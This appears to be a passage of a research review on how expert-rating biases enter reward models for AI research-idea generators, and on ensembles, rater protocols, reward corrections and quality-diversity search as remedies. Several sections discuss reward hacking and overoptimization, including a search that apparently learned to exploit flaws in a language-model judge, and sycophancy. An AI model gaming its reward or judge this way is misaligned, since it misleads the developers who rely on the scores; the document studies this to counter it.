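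Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at recognizing close calls but underestimate their uncertainty about outputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes related results from 2022 by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. They suspected the members were too similar because all had started from the same language model.

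These findings also weaken the second step of the argument against the defenses. If reward models extrapolate in the same way, they may all give a highly original idea similar scores, rightly or wrongly, and a penalty for disagreement wouldn't affect it. An ensemble might penalize moderately unusual ideas the most and the strangest ones not at all.

Researchers still use worst-case scoring despite these limits. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to training without a separate reward model by taking the lowest of several estimates of each output's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of one score. Both methods still depend on what their uncertainty estimates detect.

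### Lack of data and schools of thought

Reward models can disagree because they were trained on too few ratings of similar ideas, or because the ratings came from experts who want different things. More ratings would reduce the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

Suppose experts are split evenly among four schools of thought, and three schools would give an idea a 9 while the fourth would give it a 2. If five reward models all learn from a large pool of everyone's ratings, each will predict about 7.25. Because the models nearly agree, a pessimistic rule such as taking the lowest score barely changes the result, which hides the experts' disagreement. If the developer instead trains one model per school, the scores are 9, 9, 9 and 2, and taking the lowest lets any one school veto an idea.

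Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues used pooled ensembles, which measure lack of data, and only imperfectly. Coste and colleagues' mislabeled comparisons don't represent schools of thought either, because the errors were random, whereas a real school would consistently object to the same kind of idea. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model for each rater and used the models separately rather than combining them. An ensemble of those models would measure differences of taste, mixed with each model's fitting error.

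Original ideas probably do provoke the kind of disagreement that comes from a lack of data, since by definition few earlier proposals resemble them, but this is an inference from how reward models learn. There is less reason to think they divide experts, because the grant and journal studies found no extra disagreement about novel work. A penalty on disagreement between schools of thought might therefore fall mainly on contested ideas that aren't especially new, such as a proposal that takes sides in an old dispute over methods.

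None of these ensemble studies used research proposals. Salimi and colleagues came closest with their debating judge, which missed most of the ideas that experts had counted as matches. They don't report whether the missed ideas were more unusual than the ones it rewarded.

### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training before the reward model's errors do much damage. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect. The gold score depended on how far the generator had moved from the base generator, and limiting that distance with the penalty or by stopping early made no measurable difference to the score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

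However, the two defenses may not be equivalent for rare ideas. In Sinha and colleagues' simplified generator, which has no KL penalty, training gives each idea a push equal to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. A common idea with 10% of the output and an advantage of 0.5 initially gets a push of 0.05. An idea 1,000 times rarer with an advantage of 2.5 gets 0.00025, which is 200 times weaker. In the ideal generator at β = 4, the rare idea's two-point lead in advantage would be enough for it to overtake the common one, but early in real training the rare idea falls further behind.

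Stopping early could preserve the initial advantage of common ideas, because a rare idea may not appear before training ends, even if the reward model would have scored it much higher. With eight proposals per request, an idea that has a 0.01% chance of appearing in each proposal would turn up about once in 1,250 requests. Nobody seems to have tested this with research proposals, and a generator that has learned a general preference for unusual methods might not need to sample each one separately.

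### Fresh ratings from the same experts

Developers can also pause training, ask people to rate the generator's latest output and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\ln k$$

where $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors build up. With invented values of 1 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$ and 5 for $d$, four rounds would raise the gain in gold score from 3.4 to 4.8. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up.

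Later simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) partly support it. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting from the base generator in every round was the most robust approach, but it left less room for optimization. Restarting also discards any rare ideas that the previous round had made more common, unless the new reward model favors them too.

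Fresh ratings reduce fitting error because they train the reward model on the outputs it is now scoring. But if the same experts supply them, every new batch contains the same half-point bonus for familiar ideas. Simulations with a gold model can't reveal this bonus.

The bonus can build up over the rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's generator and the KL penalty measures distance from that generator, four rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 4. The share of familiar ideas rises from 40% to 83%, although each round looks mild. Measuring the penalty from the original base generator every time would prevent the build-up.

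As familiar ideas take over, new ratings also provide less information about unfamiliar ones. When 40% of proposals are familiar, 48% of randomly chosen pairs contain one familiar and one unfamiliar idea. That share falls to 28% when 83% of proposals are familiar, and to 2% when 99% are. A reward model fitted mainly to the latest ratings would become less certain about unfamiliar ideas, and a pessimistic rule would then mark them down further. This effect is inferred, but developers could easily guard against it by adding unfamiliar proposals to each batch that the experts rate. That would reduce disagreement caused by a lack of data, though the experts would still score those proposals half a point too low.

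## Choosing and blinding raters, and correcting the reward

New ratings from the same experts repeat their bias, so a developer who wants to reduce it has to change how she collects or uses the ratings. She can choose different raters, hide information from them, combine their answers differently, or subtract points from the finished reward. All four methods work better against prestige and presentation bias than against consensus bias.

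### Specialists, generalists and junior researchers

Specialists understand proposals in their own area best, but they also have an interest in seeing that area funded. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that both affected reviews at the NIH. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good applicants get cited more, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

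Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers almost 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with such a member were also better at picking out the strong applications. To judge the quality of rejected applications, Li looked for papers on the same subject that the applicants published soon afterward.

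The benefit of close reviewers' information slightly outweighed the harm from their favoritism. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Li measured quality by citations, some of which presumably come from the same small field, so the measure may overstate the quality of the projects the specialists chose.

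A reward model may be able to keep much of the experts' information without their favoritism if it learns from comparisons within a topic. Suppose a neurotoxicologist adds half a point to every neurotoxicology proposal. The half point affects her choice between a neurotoxicology proposal and one on heart disease, but it cancels out when she compares two neurotoxicology proposals. An idea generator usually answers one request at a time, so its training needs comparisons within a topic. These comparisons would also cancel out a general harshness toward topics near the rater's own, like the one Boudreau and colleagues found at a medical school, but not a preference for one method or school of thought within the topic.

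Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found evidence of another weakness in specialists' ratings when they analyzed 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They counted a reviewer as an expert when the match between the reviewer's publications and the proposal's text was in the top quarter. Only experts' scores predicted the funded projects' later publications, citations and public attention. But experts' top scores were further from the eventual outcome than other reviewers' top scores, while their low scores were closer. This is a problem for training, which pushes proposals toward the top scores.

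Franzoni and colleagues couldn't establish why this happens, but they found no sign that experts generally favored novel proposals. The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, so experts may have received mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. In *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, Franzoni (2025) registered a trial that avoids this problem by randomly giving each reviewer a proposal close to her own work or a more distant one. The trial compares her predictions with what the project produced.

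There is less reason to recruit raters for their fame. In the foundation's data, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores didn't predict outcomes better than other reviewers' scores.

Raters with broad expertise may be more useful than famous ones for judging ideas that cross fields. Lane (2023) reports in *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation* that evaluators whose expertise covered both fields involved in a problem had a weaker preference for feasible designs. These evaluators' comments suggest that they considered how the whole design would work, while evaluators from a single field concentrated on its components.

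Junior researchers are cheaper and easier to find. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) suggests letting them check technical details, such as proofs, and leaving judgments of impact to senior researchers, though the experiment did not test this division. It would at least keep those judgments away from people who have completed few projects.

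### What raters should and shouldn't see

Hiding authors' names and institutions takes almost no effort, and the blinding experiments suggest that it removes part of the advantage of famous authors. Blinding can't remove all of that advantage, because specialists may recognize a group from its topic or favorite method. Raters also shouldn't learn that somebody has already rejected a proposal, because *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a randomized experiment with novice reviewers, found a bias against resubmitted papers.

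A label showing whether a person or a language model wrote an idea could bias raters in either direction. Si and colleagues hid this information from all their reviewers, so their study doesn't measure how much the label affects ratings.

Putting every proposal into one format is meant to stop raters from rewarding length, headings and hype. The best evidence that this works for research ideas is still Gu and colleagues' rewriting test, but its result could be due to chance. Rewriting can also lose content. If a proposal coins a term for an unfamiliar mechanism, a language model may replace the term with the nearest familiar one and turn an original idea into a standard one. Qian and colleagues' rewritten abstracts were on average about as distinctive as the originals, but there could still be damage to the few strangest ideas. Having each unusual proposal's author check the rewritten version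 would catch most of this damage.

Raters can also score separate qualities before giving an overall verdict. *ScholarEval* (2025), a system for evaluating research ideas, separates soundness (whether the method is likely to work, given past uses) from contribution (what the idea adds to existing research). It assesses contribution on several dimensions because an idea may, for example, have a new method but a conventional evaluation. Raters who score contribution separately have to judge an idea's importance even if they doubt it is feasible.

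But the old preference can return through the overall verdict. Krieger and Nanda (2021) asked evaluators at a large pharmaceutical company to score early-stage ideas on five attributes, then divide hypothetical money among the same ideas. Evaluators gave less to ideas with uneven scores, so risky ideas with a high potential reward tended to lose to safer ones. For example, an idea scoring 9, 9, 9, 4 and 4 would tend to get less than one scoring 7 on everything, although both total 35. Penalizing uneven scores is reasonable if one weakness can make a project fail, but it is a bias if strengths can make up for weaknesses. If the separate scores are recorded, the developer can choose how to weight them instead of accepting the weights implicit in the verdict.

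Asking raters separate questions doesn't remove presentation bias either. In an experiment reported at the Peer Review Congress, people who rated conference reviews were biased by the reviews' length on every criterion as well as overall.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

Raters should score before seeing anyone else's scores, because criticism may sway them more than praise, as it did in Lane and colleagues' experiment. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, another account of that work, reports that whether the other scores came from reviewers in a similar field had no measurable effect. Choosing a more varied panel may therefore do little to protect a discussion from the stronger influence of criticism.

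Developers still have to turn independent ratings into a reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a developer pools comparisons of random pairs from people who disagree, a Bradley-Terry model ranks each idea by its average chance of beating the other ideas. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, so an idea's rank depends on the other ideas in the comparisons.

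Take the earlier contested idea, which 60% of raters score 5 and 40% score 10, and the safe idea that everyone scores 6. Add three rivals, each with a score that all raters agree on:

| Scores of the three rivals | Safe idea's average win rate | Contested idea's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 90% | 85% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 15% | 40% |

The safe idea ranks above the contested one when both are compared with weak rivals, but below it when the rivals are strong. A developer can therefore help contested ideas by including strong, uncontroversial proposals in the comparisons.

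Distributional preference learning goes further and replaces each idea's single score with a distribution of scores across raters. In one version, the developer fixes a list of evenly spaced scores, $u_1$ to $u_n$. For each idea, the model estimates the probability $p_i$ of each score. The predicted chance that idea A beats idea B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i,j} p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is greater than $u_j$, one-half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the probabilities to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

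Suppose the list runs from 1 to 10, and raters compare the contested idea with ideas that everyone scores 4, 6 and 9. It always beats the 4, and it beats both the 6 and the 9 40% of the time. No single score can explain this, because an idea that usually loses to a 6 should do even worse against a 9. A distribution with 60% of its weight on 5 and 40% on 10 predicts all three results. Its average is 7, which puts the contested idea above the safe one.

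That average depends on assuming even spacing. Raters would make the same choices if the three rivals were worth 0, 6 and 7, and the contested idea were worth 1 to its skeptics and 8 to its supporters. The contested idea would then average 3.8, below the safe idea's 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Comparisons can show that an idea is contested, but the developer needs numerical ratings to judge whether the supporters' enthusiasm outweighs the skeptics' doubts.

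The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers. Raters had compared half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the training data didn't indicate which standard they had used. In the version that fits a bell curve to each answer's scores, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% when they combined the two, so the method did detect that the labels mixed two standards.

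They also scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its average. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, this reduced how often the version with a fixed list of scores scored a harmful answer above a safe one, from 32.1% to 13.4%. Applied to research, the same rule would give the contested idea a 5 and reject it. A developer who wants contested ideas could instead use the 80th percentile, which is 10 for this idea, for a small part of the output. This would also promote ideas whose raters were careless, because the method doesn't distinguish disagreement between schools of thought from inconsistent scoring.

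Other methods record which rater gave each rating. One option is to train a separate reward model for each rater, as in Gu and colleagues' study, but this takes many ratings from every person. Jury learning uses everyone's ratings to train one model that predicts each rater's answer, and the developer then chooses a panel of raters whose predicted answers count. She could require every panel to include at least two supporters of a minority approach. This makes the choice of panel explicit, but she still has to decide which minorities should be included.

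Raters can also predict one another's answers. Suppose 40% of raters say that a contested proposal would beat the standard method, but the average prediction across all raters is that only 25% will say so. "Yes" is then more popular than expected, and one voting rule picks it even though most raters said no. The reasoning is that people who know something their colleagues don't will usually realize they are in the minority. Members of an overconfident clique might also realize they are in the minority, so the rule works only if the minority is better informed.

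All of these methods assume that raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. For example, a rater could rank a rival school's best proposal last. Experts might be tempted to do this if they knew the ratings would shape what their field works on.

### Subtracting points for a known feature

If a bias survives data collection, the developer can still penalize it during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a feature from becoming more common than it was in the base generator. Among all generators that meet this condition, theirs has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimized generator. It comes from subtracting

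$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every idea that has the feature. As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among base ideas with and without it. The penalty divides $m_1$ by $e^{\beta\lambda}$, which makes it equal to $m_0$. Since the feature's share changes in proportion to $m_1 - m_0$, it then stays where it started. Two ideas that both have the feature keep the same relative probability as in the uncorrected generator, and so do two ideas that both lack it.

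If promotional drafts get an extra half point and otherwise have the same rewards as plain ones, the penalty is exactly half a point at any β. A penalty suits promotional wording because almost any good idea can be put in plain words, so limiting the wording excludes few good ideas. Anyone can also check a count of promotional words.

Agreement with consensus is a much worse candidate for this correction, because it may carry information about quality. Suppose 40% of the base generator's ideas fit the consensus, and half of these are sound, compared with 10% of the others. An unbiased reward model gives each sound idea one point. At β = 4, consensus ideas rise to 74% of the output solely because they are sound more often. The formula would subtract 0.37 points from each of them to hold them at 40%, which would lower the share of sound ideas in the output from 95% to 91%.

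If the raters also gave consensus ideas an undeserved half point, the penalty would grow to 0.87. The calculation doesn't show how much of that penalty reflects bias. Measuring that share would require independent evidence about which ideas are sound, and with that evidence the developer could train on soundness directly.

The correction has practical limits even for wording. Shapira and colleagues warn that a generator may exploit errors in detecting the feature, for instance by using promotional phrases that aren't on the list. A similar penalty did work in a 2024 experiment they cite, in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. But Shapira and colleagues' penalty only prevents an increase, so a base generator that already uses promotional language will continue to.

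The penalty is also hard to estimate under strong optimization. At a β of 1,000, as in Tong and colleagues' training, $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring draft in each group, so one unusually high score could determine the penalty.

### A protocol for collecting ratings

A developer could combine these steps as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Collect 1,000 proposals, ten for each of 100 requests, from human researchers and several generators. Include at least three unusual approaches and two strong conventional ones per request.
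2. Rewrite every proposal under the same headings (question, method, possible results and cost) in at most 300 words, without promotional language, names of people or institutions. Ask the authors of the unusual human proposals to check that nothing important is missing, and have a specialist check the unusual generated ones.
3. Get six ratings per proposal: three from specialists, two from researchers in neighboring fields and one from a junior researcher who checks technical details. Choose the specialists by what they have published on, not where.
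4. Have each rater work alone and score soundness, chance of success and contribution if successful. Then ask for a numerical value for the proposal as one of 100 funded projects, and for a guess at the other raters' average.
5. Show 100 of the proposals to extra raters in their original wording, to measure the bonus for presentation.
6. Train the reward model to predict the distribution of scores across raters. Use its average for most of the generator's training, and the 80th percentile for one request in ten.
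7. Penalize promotional words and claims of experiments that nobody ran. Count both before and after optimization, along with mentions of famous laboratories and the year's most common methods.

At ten minutes per rating, the 6,000 main ratings would take 1,000 hours. The protocol would probably remove much of the reward for names and hype and would give ideas with a few strong supporters a better chance. Specialists would still recognize some research groups from their topics, and ratings from one year would still reflect that year's fashions.

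It would not help with a mistake that all the raters share. If every specialist wrongly believes that a method is a dead end, their scores for it will be low and close together, and they will correctly guess one another's answers, so the method will look like an ordinary bad idea. The developer could look for such mistakes by carrying out some of the proposals that raters scored lowest. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent 100 hours on each project. At that rate, 20 projects would take 2,000 hours, twice as long as the main ratings. And if one in 20 low-scoring proposals were valuable, a random sample of 20 would include none of the valuable ones 36% of the time.

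## Novelty search and quality-diversity methods

A generator trained to maximize a reward will tend to drop ideas that score slightly below the best, no matter how well a developer corrects the reward. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied search algorithms that keep such ideas. These algorithms repeatedly alter candidate designs and choose which ones to alter further. Novelty search chooses without scoring quality, while quality-diversity methods compare each candidate's quality only with that of others of the same kind.

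### Why following the score can lead to a dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure a candidate's novelty by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here dist measures how differently two candidates behave, and $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of candidate $x$. The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose novelty passed a threshold when they appeared. If $k$ is 3, a candidate with neighbors at distances of 1, 1 and 4 has a novelty of 2, while one with neighbors at 8, 10 and 12 has a novelty of 10. The algorithm makes new candidates by altering the most novel ones. As a region fills up, candidates there stop being novel and the search moves elsewhere. The algorithm uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

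Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each steered through a maze by a small neural network. They compared three versions of the search, running each 40 times per maze. One favored robots that finished close to the goal, novelty search favored robots that finished far from where others had, and the third picked robots at random.

| What the search favored | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
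|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 | 39 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lie close to the goal, and the only route to it leads away at first. Robots stuck in a dead end therefore outscored robots that had started along the right route, and the search kept altering the stuck ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that most ambitious goals have this problem.

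A reward model could mislead a research program in the same way. Early versions of a new method often work worse than the established one, so a model that rewards resemblance to today's best work might reject every step toward something better. However, Lehman and Stanley designed their maze to be misleading, so it can't show how often research has the same problem.

The comparison with research also fails in two ways. A computer can check at once whether a robot has reached the goal, but recognizing a valuable research idea may require carrying it out. The maze's outer walls also limited where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, robots could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that favored finishing near the goal. Research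 proposals have no such limit, since a generator can always produce another strange one.

### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses scores but keeps many winners. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few descriptors, which are features on which the candidates should differ. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells. For robots, the measure could be speed and the descriptors height and weight, so the grid would hold the fastest tall, light robot, the fastest short, heavy robot and so on. The algorithm fills the grid as follows:

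1. Generate some random candidates, score them and keep the best one in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and alter its occupant to make a new candidate.
3. Score the new candidate and find the cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, put the new candidate there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The new candidate may belong in a different cell from its parent, so a mediocre design in one cell can lead to an excellent one in another.

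Suppose a generator proposes ways to predict outbreaks of a crop disease, and the descriptors are the method family and the distance from current literature. After some time, the grid might hold ideas with these reward-model scores:

| | Close to the literature | Some distance away | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Simulation of spread | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Field experiment | 6.2 | 5.7 | Empty |

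Best-of-*n* would return only the idea with 7.5, while MAP-Elites returns all eight. If the generator produces a field experiment far from the literature that scores 4.1, that idea fills the empty cell. If it produces another image-recognition idea close to the literature that scores 7.3, the algorithm discards it because the idea with 7.5 already occupies that cell, even though no other idea in the grid scores higher than 7.3.

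Each idea competes only within its own cell, so unfashionable kinds of idea keep a place in the grid. If the reward model adds half a point to every idea in the left-hand column, the bonus doesn't change which ideas are kept.

A bias that varies within a cell still affects which idea wins. Suppose the distant simulation that scores 5.2 has a rival in its cell that should score 4.9 but gets an extra half point for extending a famous laboratory's method. The rival scores 5.4, and the algorithm deletes the better idea. A bias toward familiar ideas can also survive if the bonus for familiarity shrinks gradually with distance from the literature. The winner in each cell will then tend to come from the side nearest the literature, so the ideas in the right-hand column may be barely distant enough to belong there.

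The descriptors also determine which differences count. Two simulations at the same distance from the literature compete for one place, even if one is about where the disease will spread and the other is about why some farms escape it. Lehman and Stanley tested how much detail novelty search needs. When they divided the hard maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, the search still worked but took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because that description treats robots in opposite corners as the same. Coarse descriptors may therefore be good enough for research ideas, provided they don't put very different approaches in the same cell.

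### Language models that judge both quality and kind

A computer can measure a robot's height and weight, but placing a text in a grid takes judgment. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models to write new texts from existing ones, score their quality and assign them to cells. The texts were opinions about eating vegetables, short stories about a spy and a politician, and poems. The cells represented features such as genre or whether the ending was happy or tragic.

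The team's main measure adds up the best quality score in each cell. For poems, with GPT-4 as writer and judge, the method scored 130, compared with 76 for the same number of poems written independently. Human ratings of the opinions and stories were less favorable. On a human version of the measure, the method scored 0.772, compared with 0.767 for repeating a fixed prompt with three good examples. People also gave the fixed prompt's texts higher quality ratings on average. The method clearly beat the 0.650 scored by a search that optimized only the language model's quality score.

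The researchers and some colleagues rated the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings agreed less with the language model's among the texts it scored highest, and Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had learned to exploit flaws in the model's scoring. The grid also shaped the stories in unwanted ways. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted.

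### Training a generator to prefer rare, good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds variety into the generator's training. For each request, the generator writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The generator is then trained to prefer the rarest of the high-scoring answers to the most common of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary direct preference optimization would train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

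Suppose scores in the pool run from 2 to 8, and "near" the top score means within 30% of that range. Every answer above 6.2 then counts as good. An unusual idea that scores 6.5 can become the preferred example even though a common idea scores 8. A half-point bonus for familiarity therefore matters only if it changes which ideas pass the cut-off.

In one test, models generated 10,000 imaginary people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. On average across the three attributes, distinct answers made up 54% of valid answers with the new method, 24% with the original model and 9% with ordinary preference optimization applied in the same way. In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. The new method's lists contained 75% more distinct words than those from ordinary preference optimization, but their reward-model scores were 6% lower.

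A reward model, not people, judged quality in these comparisons, and some of the variety may be superficial. For example, the method's word lists for the title "The Eyes of the World" included "perspicacious" and "ennui". When a model turned such lists into paragraph-long stories, the advantage in distinct words fell to 15%, partly because all stories need many of the same ordinary words. None of these tasks involved research ideas.

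### Different suggestions for different researchers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, address variety across a whole research community. Their system, DivAlign, reads a researcher's publications and proposes five directions. A language model scores how well each direction fits the researcher, based on whether she could carry it out, understand the literature and learn something new. The system then assigns one direction to each person, choosing at every step the remaining pair of researcher and direction with the highest value of

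$$\text{fit} - 0.2 \times \text{similarity to the closest direction already assigned}$$

A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.62. One with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.68, so the system ranks it higher.

When a simpler system proposed one direction for each of 95 AI researchers, the directions had an average similarity of 0.704 to their nearest neighbor. Choosing the best fit from five candidates lowered this to 0.663. Adding the similarity penalty lowered it to 0.608 and barely reduced fit (from 0.774 to 0.773). Some of that last drop was inevitable, because the system penalizes the same kind of similarity that the test measures.

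Sixteen AI researchers also made 64 blind comparisons between sets of five directions. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often than the simpler system's for coverage, distinctness and quality. They didn't compare DivAlign with the version that lacked the similarity penalty, so their preferences don't measure how much the penalty helped. A language model, rather than these researchers, judged how well directions fitted individuals. When a second model rescored the candidates, the two models agreed on the best one for only 29 of the 95 researchers, compared with 19 expected by chance.

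With the similarity penalty switched off, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a stronger generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised rather than lowered the average nearest-neighbor similarity, from 0.663 to 0.689.

### Borrowing ideas from distant fields

A grid or a similarity penalty can only choose among ideas that the generator proposes. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) describes a method meant to widen the range of those ideas. A language model lists the objects in a biomedical problem and the relations between them, finds a problem in another field with similar relations, and looks for solutions there.

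The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a set contains. For each problem, 150 solutions from ordinary prompts were equivalent to about 6 different ones. Asking for solutions from other fields raised this to about 8, and using analogies raised it to about 16. Human judges found the analogy-based solution more novel than the one from another field 78% of the time, and they considered the analogy-based solutions reasonable approaches 67% of the time.

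Shen and colleagues also implemented four of the ideas. One came from chess programs, which value a piece partly by where it stands on the board. The team applied the same principle to short strands of genetic material used in drugs, where the effect of a pattern depends on its position. Adding position values improved a simple model's predictions on five of six data sets under one way of splitting the data and on all six under another. These results are better evidence than a novelty rating, but the team picked one promising solution for each of four problems, so the results don't show how often such ideas work.

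Evolutionary research systems improve ideas over many rounds, but this doesn't guarantee variety. Shen and colleagues describe the AI Co-scientist, which develops hypotheses through tournament-based evolution and has produced promising disease targets. If judges in a knockout tournament prefer a familiar idea to an equally good unfamiliar one 62% of the time, an unfamiliar idea has a 5% chance of beating three familiar rivals in a row, while a familiar idea has a 24% chance of beating three unfamiliar ones. Holding a separate tournament in each cell of a grid would keep familiar ideas from eliminating unfamiliar ones, if the cells separated the two.

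### Strange ideas and strange wording

One objection to all these methods is that strange ideas are usually bad. The maze without outer walls is evidence for this, as are the solutions that Shen and colleagues' judges didn't find reasonable. Quality-diversity methods address this problem with a quality score, but for research ideas that score comes from the reward model whose bias the methods are supposed to counteract.

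A compromise is to use the reward model only to remove weak ideas, then select a varied set from the rest. Reviewers seem better at recognizing poor work than at ranking good work, so this approach relies on the more reliable part of their judgment. It would still discard good ideas that reviewers mistake for poor ones.

Many measures of variety also have a weakness, because they compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning but also reflect its wording. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's fit scores with a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity between directions fell slightly, but the similarity between nearest neighbors rose. The team attributes the lower average to surface differences in the text.

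Developers can easily test whether a diversity measure is responding to wording rather than ideas by rewording one idea ten times. A good measure should count the ten versions as roughly one idea. Developers can also rewrite all proposals in a standard form before measuring the distances between them, and ask researchers to check a sample of the pairs that the measure rates as most different.

### Paying to test more ideas

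Evaluating so many candidates can take a lot of time. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations on average to solve the hard maze. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent 100 hours per project, so 35,000 projects would take 3.5 million hours at that rate.

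*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) reduces the number of evaluations needed by training a model to predict their results. For research ideas, this helps against expert bias only if the model learns from measured results, because a model of experts' opinions would be another reward model. Mouret's own proposal relies on the winners in different cells having much in common. That could backfire with a biased reward, since their shared feature may be the one that the reward model scores too highly.

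Developers could also run short pilot studies. As an invented example, suppose a developer has nine ideas, one from each cell, and only one is valuable. A valuable idea passes a ten-hour pilot 80% of the time, and a poor one passes 25% of the time. Piloting all nine and completing those that pass would take about 370 hours on average, compared with 900 hours for completing everything, and would find the valuable idea 80% of the time. But pilots are also biased toward projects that show results early, so they could reject a slow but promising method, just as the search for the goal rejected robots on the right route.

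A funder can also stop relying on scores where they predict little. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder chooses randomly among the rest, sometimes after accepting a few outstanding ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants by lottery.

Evidence from ordinary grants suggests that a lottery need not reduce productivity much. Fang and colleagues' result for NIH grants in the top fifth corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1 between score and productivity. If both follow bell curves, choosing the better-scoring half of such proposals instead of a random half would raise average productivity by only 0.08 standard deviations. If half of the proposals were fashionable and their scores were inflated by half a standard deviation, choosing by score would make 60% of the winners fashionable, compared with 50% under a lottery.

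A lottery can't select ideas that are missing from the pool. If 99% of a generator's proposals are familiar, 99% of the winners will be too, on average. Drawing one proposal from each cell of a grid would avoid this, but only for differences that the descriptors measure.

Alternatively, a developer could reserve a fifth of the budget for ideas that the reward model ranks low but that pass a basic check for soundness. If these projects were half as valuable as the others, the total value would fall by 10%, but the developer would have measured results to use in correcting mistakes that all the raters share.
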